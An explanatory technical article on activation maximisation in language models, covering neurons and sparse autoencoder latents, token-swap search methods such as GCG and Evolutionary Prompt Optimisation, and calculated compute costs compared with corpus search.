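# The computational cost and model-specificity of activation maximisation in large language models

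## What activation maximisation is, and why text makes it hard

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what a single part of a trained neural network responds to. Researchers choose one unit, hold the network's weights (the numbers set in training) fixed, and search for the input that makes the unit's output as large as possible. That input, an image for a vision network or a short text for a language model, is evidence about what the unit does. The method came from computer vision and is harder to apply to language models because text, unlike an image, cannot be changed by small degrees. The search must also be repeated for every unit, and its result is specific to the weights used.

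### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual design, a transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it. The model first looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d can be several thousand. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

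Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a probability for every possible next token.

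A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one unit of a feed-forward part. It outputs one number for each token, its activation:

n = g(x · w_in)

Here x is the residual stream vector at that token, w_in is a vector of the neuron's weights, and g is a simple nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The product x · w_in is large when x has a large component in the direction of w_in, so w_in acts as a kind of template. The layer then multiplies a second vector, w_out, by the activation n and adds the result to the residual stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calls w_in the neuron's key and w_out its value, which are the common names.

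Many current models, Llama 3 among them, have a gated version of this layer, in which two weight vectors read from the residual stream and the activation is a product:

n = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up)

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses this quantity as a neuron's activation. Because the second factor can be negative, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and a researcher may want to look for inputs that produce each.

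The formulas are short, but x is a complicated function of the text. By the middle of the network it contains the outputs of many earlier layers and, through attention, information from many earlier tokens. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) replaced single tokens in short texts that excited a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, and measured how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended on words further back. Nobody can read the preferred text of such a neuron directly from w_in, so finding it requires a search.

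Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Thompson and colleagues found, for instance, that activations above 5 in one layer 10 neuron of Pythia-12B came almost always from phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", while many other kinds of text produced activations up to 5. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both produce large activations and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions and so must spread them over shared neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise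 even when a model has enough dimensions for its features.

Sparse autoencoders are one response. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations at one location as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. If h is the vector of activations, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b), and then reconstructs h ≈ W_dec z

where σ is again a nonlinear function, b is a vector of constants, and z has several times as many entries as h. The basic version of the training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the entries of z, so that for any given token nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may play no causal part in what the model does. For the purposes of a search it makes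 little difference whether the target is a neuron, a latent, some other direction in the residual stream or a group of these. All that the search needs is a number that depends on the input.

### The method and its origin in vision

Write f(x) for the activation of the target on an input x. Activation maximisation looks for

x* = argmax f(x)

that is, the x for which f(x) is largest, with every weight of the model frozen. For a text, f needs one more convention, because a neuron or latent has a separate activation at each token. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, for example, take the activation at the last token.

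The name and the formula go back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 by 12). Their search starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient of f, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and moves the whole image a small step in that direction. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the step as

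x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

with η for the size of the step, and point out that it mirrors ordinary training, which adjusts the weights where this procedure adjusts the input. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after every step to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the real examples. Without some such bound, a search could raise the activation of many units just by making the pixel values bigger.

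They expected that a search from a random start might stop at a local maximum instead of the highest one. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. They could not rule out that this consistency depended on using small networks and simple images, and it does not carry over to text.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the best-known development of the idea, applied it to GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier. Plain gradient ascent on that network produced images full of high-frequency noise that strongly activated the target but meant nothing to a human viewer. Recognisable pictures required extra constraints, such as penalties on noise, or small random shifts and rotations of the image during the search, so that only patterns robust to them survived. Adding a term that pushed several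 results apart also revealed polysemantic units, including one that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

### Why text resists gradient ascent

All of this relies on making small changes to an image. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to apply the method to BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and they use colours to explain why text makes this hard. A pixel can go from green to red by losing a little green and gaining a little red at each step, and it remains a valid pixel throughout, but there is no series of small steps from the word "green" to the word "red".

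Gradient ascent can be run on the embeddings instead, because they are vectors of real numbers and the activation has a gradient with respect to them. But the embedding table holds only one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a point between two of those vectors does not correspond to any text. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found that the cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest real word averaged 0.24 in a small network trained on image captions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

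One can still replace each vector with the nearest token, but this may not preserve the activation. When Poerner and colleagues tried it, the resulting word sequences activated their targets less than passages taken from a collection of captions. One reason is that the nearest token can be far from the vector it replaces. Another is that the activation can change abruptly even between close neighbours. Bäuerle and Wexler took a BERT neuron that responded strongly to the word "for" in a certain sentence and tried the words with the closest embeddings. None of them would have ranked among the thirty most activating words for that position. A search that landed very near "for" in embedding space, but nearer to one of these neighbours, would have ended with a word that produced almost no activation.

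A more careful version lets the search use a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually forces the weight onto one of them. It worked well on the caption network but unreliably on BERT, even though each BERT search began from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated the neuron. In one failed run, Bäuerle and Wexler could see that the search had given the best word, "hands", very little weight early on, when mixtures of other tokens scored better, and could not raise that weight later. The search ended with a choice between three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much.

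A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^56 texts of twelve tokens, far too many to try. Later algorithms therefore work with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to shortlist replacements to test.

Even a successful search tends to return gibberish, just as the image searches returned noise, because most token sequences are not language and nothing in f(x) favours the few that are. The usual remedy is to reward fluency, meaning the text's probability under a language model. The standard measure is the average cross-entropy per token, which is the mean negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in turn, so lower figures mean more fluent text. Thompson and colleagues report that twelve-token extracts from the Pile, a large public collection of text, average 3.7 under Pythia-12B, and they treat anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

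### Searching a corpus instead

Corpus search is a simpler way to find inputs that excite a neuron. It runs the model over a large body of text, records the activations, and keeps the passages with the highest values, which are called the neuron's top examples. Cardoso and colleagues call it the standard approach for language models. A single pass over the corpus finds top examples for thousands of neurons, and because the passages are real text, they are inputs the model could actually encounter. Olah and colleagues, though they argue for optimisation, concede that a collection of real examples shows a variety that one optimised input lacks, including inputs that excite a unit only moderately.

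Erhan and colleagues had already considered picking the training images that most activate a unit, and their objections also apply to text. It is unclear how many examples to keep, or how to combine them into one account of the unit. Often only part of an example causes the activation, and inspection may not reveal which part.

Corpus search also misses whatever the corpus lacks. Using optimisation, Thompson and colleagues found that the "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a corpus search would need a great deal of text to turn up. Optimisation also produced doubled phrases such as "i.e. for example", which people hardly ever write and which excite the neuron more than either phrase alone. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, whereas a list of ordinary passages would suggest that any one phrase was enough.

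Properties that occur together in the corpus are also hard to tell apart. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a topic that appears mostly in one language, so that the top examples cannot show whether a latent responds to the topic or to the language. Poerner and colleagues found a real case in their caption network, in a neuron associated with the word "race". The optimised text contained both horse-riding words and a misspelt "motorcycles", and reached an activation of 13.32. The best passage in the corpus, "finish line at a horse", reached 9.45 and on its own would have suggested that the neuron was about horse racing.

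The third argument for optimisation, made by Olah and colleagues, is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. A corpus passage that activates a neuron does cause the activation, but it may also contain words that contribute nothing to it. A caption, for example, contains "a" and "and" because English requires them, whether or not they affect the neuron. Nothing in an unconstrained search favours a word that does not raise the activation. Poerner and colleagues found that texts optimised for the part of a caption network that predicted image content rarely contained such function words. They concluded that this part of the network ignored them, although the corpus passages had suggested that it did not.

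The argument for optimisation is weaker when the search has to produce fluent text, because a reward for fluency brings back the words that usually go together, and with them the ambiguity that optimisation was meant to remove. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum for images that runs from unconstrained optimisation, which avoids misleading correlations but produces inputs far from anything the network receives in use, to real examples. Texts lie on the same spectrum. Unconstrained results also contain stray elements: one optimised text for a food-related neuron in the caption network reads "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", and it is unclear why "fangs" appears. The strongest input also may not represent a neuron's everyday behaviour, which is a problem for top examples as well as optimised texts.

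### Cost and model-specificity

Besides the input, the function f in the definition depends on the target it measures and the model's weights. Each raises a question about how useful the method can be.

Each new target needs its own search. Thompson and colleagues note that the compute needed for optimisation grows in proportion to the number of targets, whereas a corpus search takes a largely fixed amount that thousands of targets can share. Optimisation therefore takes less compute for a handful of neurons, but models have far more. According to Elhage and colleagues, a feed-forward layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Pythia-12B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so at that ratio each layer has about 20,000 neurons. One question, then, is how much compute it would take to run the search for every neuron in a model.

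The other question is whether the result holds for any model except the one that produced it. Neurons have no fixed order, so swapping two of them in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. The fifth neuron of layer 10 in one model therefore has no special connection with the fifth neuron of layer 10 in a separately trained model, and a researcher has to look for a counterpart, which may not exist. If a model is instead trained further from the same weights, its neurons keep their places, but their behaviour may have shifted. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, and less for the stronger view that their internal representations converge.

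If optimised texts carried over from model to model, researchers could save compute by running the search once, perhaps on a small model, and reusing the results. Cardoso and colleagues rule this out for SAE latents on the grounds that latents are specific to each model.

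## How a text is optimised for one neuron

Early algorithms for text converted their result into words only at the end. Current ones change a real text one token at a time, so they can measure the neuron's true activation at every step.

### Searching through mixtures of tokens

The method that Poerner and colleagues applied to their caption network in 2018 treats looking up an embedding as matrix multiplication. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's row. If the entries may take other values, the product is a weighted mixture of embeddings, and gradient ascent can adjust the weights.

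The difficulty is to end up with something close to a one-hot vector. Without any constraint, the weights can become very large or negative, unlike anything the network met in training. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, but the best mixture may still spread over many words. Poerner and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise and a temperature:

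p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ]

Here q is the list of softmax weights, g is a list of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. The search gradually lowers τ, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. Without the noise, three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep those weights at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first token has 99.4% of the weight. The noise makes the token with the most weight a random draw from q, so it can be one that has a lower weight in q.

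In the caption network, the five-word texts from the Gumbel-softmax search activated their targets significantly more than the best five-word sequences in the corpus. This held for 160 randomly chosen output units and for groups of hidden units. Searches with plain softmax weights or unconstrained weights were not competitive. For the unit that predicts "umbrella", the best corpus sequence was "a woman sitting under an", with an activation of 13.28, and the search found "campbell lawn raincoat under an", with 17.54.

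BERT was much harder, as the earlier example of the lost word "hands" shows. Bäuerle and Wexler had some success when the search could change only one word of a sentence, and less when it could change all of them. They then used the same procedure to find a text that reproduced the activations of an entire layer on a known sentence. This worked comparatively well, especially in the early layers, so the relaxation was not the whole problem. A likely explanation is that hundreds of activations constrain the input far more tightly than one does.

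Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They sampled 924 units across 12 layers, taking as units the 768 numbers that the feed-forward part of each BERT layer outputs, not the neurons inside it. For each unit, they ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent on a single token position, adjusting vocabulary weights that could take any value, and then looked for the nearest real word.

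The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, against 1.28 for the most activating single word. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged only 0.124, which is less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the units, the nearest word was not the most activating one. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that individual units do not encode words, but they also mention that the vectors could be adversarial inputs from an uninterpretable region of the space. The 33-fold gap does not favour either explanation, because an unrestricted search of a 768-dimensional space will nearly always find a higher activation than a choice among 30,000 fixed points.

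Baeumel and colleagues had more success with groups of units. They chose a word, found the units that it excited most relative to each unit's maximum, and optimised a vector for the whole group. The nearest word to the result was the original word in 67% of cases with 250 units, but never with 10. They suggest that BERT may encode a word in 250 to 450 neurons. But they had used the word to select the units, so the result may show only how many activations are needed to identify an input. That would fit Bäuerle and Wexler's success with whole layers. Baeumel and colleagues published their vectors so that others need not repeat the computation.

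When the input is a single token, a gradient search can be checked against the right answer. *Language Model Features*, an online article, does this for the smallest version of GPT-2 by running the model on all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. For four output units, gradient descent on the embedding returned "for", "im", "G" and "$", none of which was the most activating token. Adding a softmax did not fix this.

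### Estimating the effect of a swap

Current methods use the gradient to predict what would happen if one real token replaced another. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the idea to find small changes, such as a single altered character, that make a text classifier fail. For the activation of a neuron, the estimate is

f(t′) − f(t) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇f

where t is the current text, t′ is the same text with one token replaced, e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens, and ∇f is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. This is the usual straight-line approximation from calculus, slope times distance.

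Using the gradient to estimate the effect of token swaps is attractive because it takes little computation. One forward pass through the model gives the activation, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every position. Each swap can then be estimated with one dot product. Without the gradient, every possible swap would need its own forward pass, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. For a text of twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would be about 600,000 passes.

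The estimate can be badly wrong, because the slope holds only near the old embedding and the new token may be far away. Suppose that embeddings have just two dimensions and that a neuron's activation depends on the embedding (x, y) at one position as

f = 4 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

which has its peak at (1, 1). The current token is at (0, 0), where the activation is 2 and the gradient is (2, 2). There are three candidates to replace it:

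| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | +8 | −2 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | +3 | +1.75 |
| C | (0, −1) | −2 | −3 |

The estimate ranks A first because A lies furthest in the direction that initially increases the activation. But the activation peaks and then falls before reaching A, so B is the right choice, since swapping in A would cut the activation to zero.

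Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, a method for finding prompts that draw out what BERT-like models know, dealt with this by using the estimate only to shortlist the k tokens with the highest values. They then ran the model once on each resulting prompt and kept the best. In the toy example, a shortlist of two would contain A and B, and B would be kept after testing. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which looks for changes to a text that make it worse training material for another model, still applies the swap with the highest estimate without testing it first.

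Measurements on real models support testing candidate swaps rather than relying on the gradient estimate alone. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which uses the estimate to attack text-retrieval systems, reports that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues studied 50 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the highest estimates and recorded the rank of each one that raised the activation. Improvements were spread almost evenly across those ranks, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they instead took candidates from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, they found many improvements that the estimate had ranked very low, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

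### Greedy coordinate gradient and beam search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 algorithm, repeats the shortlist and the test. It starts from a text of random tokens, for example ten. In each iteration it computes the estimate for every token at every position and shortlists the k best tokens for each position. It then samples a batch of candidate texts, each of which differs from the current text by one shortlisted token, runs the model on all of them, and continues from the candidate with the highest activation. It is called "greedy" because it always takes the best candidate it has tested, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

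Beam search builds the text from left to right and uses no gradients, so it needs no backward passes. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested keeps a set of partial texts, called the beam. At each step, it extends every text in the beam by one token in several ways, sampling the new tokens from the model's own next-token predictions. It then measures the activation of each extended text and keeps the best ones as the new beam. They used a beam of 128 texts and 32 extensions of each, so each step produces 4,096 candidates, and a ten-token text takes ten steps. A single forward pass both measures a candidate's activation and supplies the predictions for extending it. The resulting texts tend to be fairly fluent, because every token was a plausible continuation when the search added it.

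The main weakness is that the search cannot revise the beginning of a text after adding later tokens. Cardoso and colleagues describe a related problem for targets whose activation they read at the last token. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", the search has to add another "foo" at each step to keep the activation high. This produces a string of repetitions, although a single "foo" after a more suitable context might have been better. *Language Model Features* reports a similar result from a left-to-right search on GPT-2, which uses a beam of one text and tries the entire vocabulary at each step. For one unit in the fourth layer, the search returned "watched watched watched watched".

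### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) from GCG in order to get readable texts. They subtract a penalty for lack of fluency from the activation:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

H(t) is the average cross-entropy per token of the text t, and λ sets how much activation offsets one unit of cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues took the neurons from Pythia-12B and used the same model to measure fluency. A different model can measure fluency if it divides text into the same tokens, and they report that using larger models for this leads to texts that people find easier to understand.

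The choice of λ matters a great deal. The table gives three texts that EPO found for one layer 2 neuron in Pythia-12B, with their scores at three values of λ.

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | **−37.5** |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | **−1.60** | −58.4 |
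| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | **5.51** | −5.25 | −112.9 |

A small penalty favours the gibberish in the bottom row. A large one favours an ordinary phrase that does not activate the neuron at all. The most informative compromise differs from neuron to neuron, and Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance. EPO therefore searches with several values at once, as follows:

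1. Start with a population of M = 8 texts, each made of 12 random tokens. There are also eight values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist the k = 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make r = 32 children of each text. A child is a copy of its parent with one change: a random position gets a random token from that position's shortlist.
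4. Run the model on all 256 children to measure their activation and cross-entropy. For each of the eight values of λ, select the child with the highest score. The selected children are the next population.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T = 300 iterations, with a restart every 30.

A child that scores highest for several values of λ takes several of the eight places. When Thompson and colleagues required eight different children, the results were substantially worse. At a restart, the algorithm picks a random value of λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text with the best score at that value and deletes the rest. The population is less varied for a few iterations, but after about ten iterations it usually contains better texts than before the restart at every level of fluency.

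A run outputs a Pareto frontier, the set of texts that no other text beat on both activation and fluency. The frontier ranges from fluent texts that activate the neuron weakly to gibberish that activates it strongly. With a population of one and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

Thompson and colleagues did not tune the settings systematically, though they say that bad settings prevent EPO from producing fluent text. They chose their settings to favour variety over speed. In their experience, a shortlist of 32 tokens per position instead of 512 makes the search converge faster, but on much less fluent texts. The range of λ suits activations of roughly the same size as the cross-entropy, so a target with much larger activations would need a different range.

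### How the search narrows and where it gets stuck

There are 2 × 10^56 possible texts of twelve tokens. EPO changes one token at a time, so each parent has only about 600,000 possible variants. The shortlists reduce these to 12 × 512 = 6,144, and the search tests 32 of them at random. With eight parents, EPO tests 256 texts per iteration and 76,800 in a full run.

The search misses some good swaps. The estimate may leave the best one off the shortlist, as would happen in the toy example with a shortlist of one. Even if the best swap is on the shortlist, the chance that a parent's 32 children include it is only about 1 in 190. The search may find a missed swap in a later iteration, so these misses mostly just slow it down.

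The restriction to single swaps is a more serious problem, because some improvements require two changes at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. As an invented illustration, suppose a neuron responds to giraffes and the vocabulary splits "giraffe" into "gir" and "affe". The search would have to replace both "tame" and "dog" to turn "saw a tame dog" into "saw a giraffe".

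| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "saw a tame dog" | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.60 |
| "saw a gir dog" | 2.0 | 5.5 | −3.5 | 1.45 |
| "saw a tame affe" | 2.2 | 5.5 | −3.3 | 1.65 |
| "saw a giraffe" | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.58 |

At λ = 1 the last text scores much the best, but both intermediate texts score worse than the starting point, so a search using only that penalty would discard them. A population with different penalties helps here. At λ = 0.1 the small gain in activation from "affe" outweighs the loss of fluency, so "saw a tame affe" can be kept at that penalty until a later swap completes the word. The new text would then also score best at λ = 1. If "affe" on its own added nothing to the activation, this would not work either.

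Different starting points and random choices can lead to very different results. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting text on a set of mostly difficult latents. The median gap between the best and worst final activations was 20% of the latent's highest activation in the corpus. Starting from text the model had written gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Across 60 EPO runs on a single Pythia-12B neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

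Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens as well as swap them. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the problem to improvements that need several coordinated changes. In its variants of EPO, another language model occasionally rewrites larger parts of the text. The simplest precaution is to run the search several times from different starting texts and keep the best result, which multiplies the computation for each neuron by the number of runs.

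## Calculating the cost for a whole model

We can use published settings and timings to estimate how much computation optimisation would take for every neuron in a model. The published measurements cover single runs and single scans, so the whole-model totals below are calculated from them rather than measured directly.

### The break-even point

A convenient unit of cost is one token passing forward through the model. Suppose that a search makes S runs for each target and that each run lasts T iterations. In every iteration it keeps M texts of n tokens and tests r altered copies of each. The tests for one target then take

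C = S · T · M · r · n

tokens, and N targets take N · C. A corpus search takes D tokens, the length of the corpus, whether it records ten targets or a million. The two methods use the same number of tokens when the number of targets is

N* = D / C

With fewer targets than N*, optimisation takes less computation, and with more targets the corpus search does.

The formula for C leaves out the gradients. Each iteration needs one gradient for each of the M texts. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so a gradient, with its required forward pass, takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Including the gradients changes C to S · T · M · n · (r + 3).

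EPO's published settings are T = 300, M = 8, r = 32 and n = 12, so one run tests 921,600 tokens of candidate text. Thompson and colleagues compared its results with the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. One pass over a corpus of that size takes about as much computation as running EPO on 540 targets, or about 500 if gradients are included. That is less than 3% of the neurons in one layer of Pythia-12B. The whole model has 737,280 neurons (36 layers of 20,480), and one run for each would take about 680 billion tokens, about 1,360 times the size of the corpus.

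One run per target may not be enough, because results vary so much between runs. If every target received 60 runs, as did the neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied most closely, C would be 55 million tokens and the break-even point would fall to about 9 targets.

The break-even point depends just as much on the choice of corpus. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes top examples for SAE latents, uses 36,864 texts of 128 tokens for Gemma 2 2B, or 4.7 million tokens. Against that corpus, single EPO runs break even at about 5 targets. Rare triggers raise the break-even point. If a misspelling occurs once in ten billion tokens, a corpus search has to cover roughly that much text to find it, and the break-even point rises to nearly 11,000 targets.

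*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for a different way of finding inputs. Its tool feeds Gemma 2 2B one vocabulary token at a time, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and records which tokens activate a latent. This first scan runs once for all targets and covers 255,994 tokens, or 511,988 token positions counting the markers. An AI agent can then request further scans that place the tokens in other contexts.

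In a trial on 100 latents, the further scans added 8.27 million positions. On average, a single latent would need 594,730 positions, 87% fewer than Neuronpedia's corpus. All 100 together needed 8.79 million, 86% more than the corpus. At these averages, the break-even point is about 51 latents. This is higher than for EPO because the targets share the first scan and only five of the 100 latents, all in layer 18, needed further scans.

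Liu and colleagues warn that token positions don't measure computation or time. Their count also excludes the text that the agent itself processes. In their main comparison, the agent used a far larger model than Gemma 2 2B and processed about 758,000 tokens per latent.

### From tokens to time

A corpus search can process long texts in large batches and in any order. Optimisation has to finish each iteration before starting the next, and an EPO iteration tests only 256 short texts, or 3,072 tokens, which may leave much of a GPU idle.

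In the published timings, run time is only loosely related to the number of tokens processed. An EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 GPU, processing roughly 4,600 candidate tokens per second. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds for individual runs on Gemma 2 2B, using an A40, a comparable GPU. Their version of GCG tests at most 96,000 candidate tokens per run, about a tenth as many as EPO, on a model about a fifth of the size. If time were proportional to computation, such a run would take around 4 seconds.

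Corpus passes also vary in speed. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that saving the activations of Mistral 7B on one billion tokens took about 60 hours, or 4,600 tokens per second. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about 5 hours on an A100 GPU for 24 million tokens, or 1,300 per second, but this pass also computed and stored the activations of transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs.

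At the Mistral rate, adjusted only for model size, running 500 million tokens through Pythia-12B would take about 51 hours. EPO could complete about 930 runs in that time, compared with the 540 estimated from the token count. Both figures are approximate because the hardware differed, but they are far smaller than the number of neurons in Pythia-12B, which is 737,280.

The two groups that profiled EPO disagree about what makes it slow. Thompson and colleagues blame the forward pass that every candidate requires, while Graham and colleagues report that the backward pass takes most of the time and memory. By the formula, gradients account for less than 9% of the computation at the original settings, which supports the first explanation. Gradients would require more computation than the candidates only if each text had fewer than three children. Memory limits can still make a backward pass slower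 in practice than this count suggests.

The table extends the measured times to whole models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the number of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. The number of latents is the total assuming one SAE with 16,384 latents on the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers. Cardoso and colleagues drew their sample from this set.

| Timing from | Targets | Number of targets | Seconds per target | GPU-hours (calculated) |
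|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Pythia-12B neurons | 737,280 | 200 | 41,000 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B latents | 425,984 | 80 | 9,500 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B neurons | 239,616 | 80 | 5,300 |
| Graham and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B latents | 425,984 | 472.5 | 56,000 |

Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per EPO step and used 150 steps from each of three starting texts, which gives the 472.5 seconds. With one starting text, the total would be about 19,000 GPU-hours. In their variants of EPO, the open model that fills in parts of the text adds about 5 seconds to a run of 158 seconds. GPT-4o adds up to 20 seconds, or 13%, which is more than the "negligible" overhead they describe.

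*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports about five minutes per latent with its own version of EPO, which runs on Google's TPU chips. The method tests 128 candidates for each of 8 texts over 750 iterations, and each text has 20 tokens to optimise. That makes 15.4 million tokens, more than three times Neuronpedia's corpus for Gemma 2 2B, so a search of a corpus the size of Neuronpedia's takes fewer tokens even for a single latent. Shabalin and colleagues recommend the method for examining individual latents during development and consider it inefficient for processing many at once.

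A large company could afford the compute for any of these totals. The 41,000 GPU-hours for Pythia-12B would take 4.7 years on one GPU, but less than two days on a thousand, and would cost $41,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour. But corpus search would need far less compute, covering the same neurons in about 30 GPU-hours if it processed tokens at the same rate as EPO.

Corpus search keeps this advantage only until it has found the top examples. After that, any work done on each target again grows with the number of targets. In *Circuit Insights*, analysing the inputs of 1,000 features took about 8 GPU-hours, or 29 seconds each. Writing descriptions also adds a small cost for every latent. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives a price of about $65 for one set of GPT-2 SAEs with a small commercial model.

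### Groups of neurons

A researcher may want to know what excites several neurons together. Pythia-12B has about 272 billion pairs of neurons. At 200 seconds per pair, optimising a text for every pair would take 1.7 million years on one GPU.

Even a single pair can be difficult. If the search maximises the sum of two activations, it may raise one and neglect the other. Shabalin and colleagues, and later Cardoso and colleagues, combined the activations a and b in a way that rewards balance (Shabalin and colleagues also added an offset):

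F = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 8 and 0 have the same sum as 4 and 4, but F is 8 in the first case and 4,096 in the second. Cardoso and colleagues used this objective to find a text containing "Stark magnet" for two latents, one responding to Marvel films and the other to magnets. Other pairs did not work, since it may be impossible to excite two latents at the same token when each responds to a few specific words. Shabalin and colleagues tried to combine latents for Wonder Woman and for legalisation, and could excite both at one token only by giving fluency very little weight. They also spent a few minutes trying to write such a text by hand and came up with "Wonder-weed", but each half excited a different latent.

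The computation needed for a corpus search depends on when the researcher chooses the group of neurons. A scan can record the sum of any pair named in advance with almost no extra computation. In principle, it could form all 272 billion pair sums at every token, for about eleven times the arithmetic of running the model. Doing the same for triples would take far more arithmetic, because there are about 67 million billion of them. He, Daum and colleagues (2021) note in *DeepEverest*, a paper on image classifiers, that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer.

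A group that becomes interesting only after the scan causes a different problem, because the saved top examples may not include the right passage. In this invented case, three passages excite two neurons as follows:

| Passage | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

If the scan keeps only the best passage for each neuron, it discards passage 3, which is the best one for the pair. Finding passage 3 then requires running the model over the corpus again, unless someone stored all the activations.

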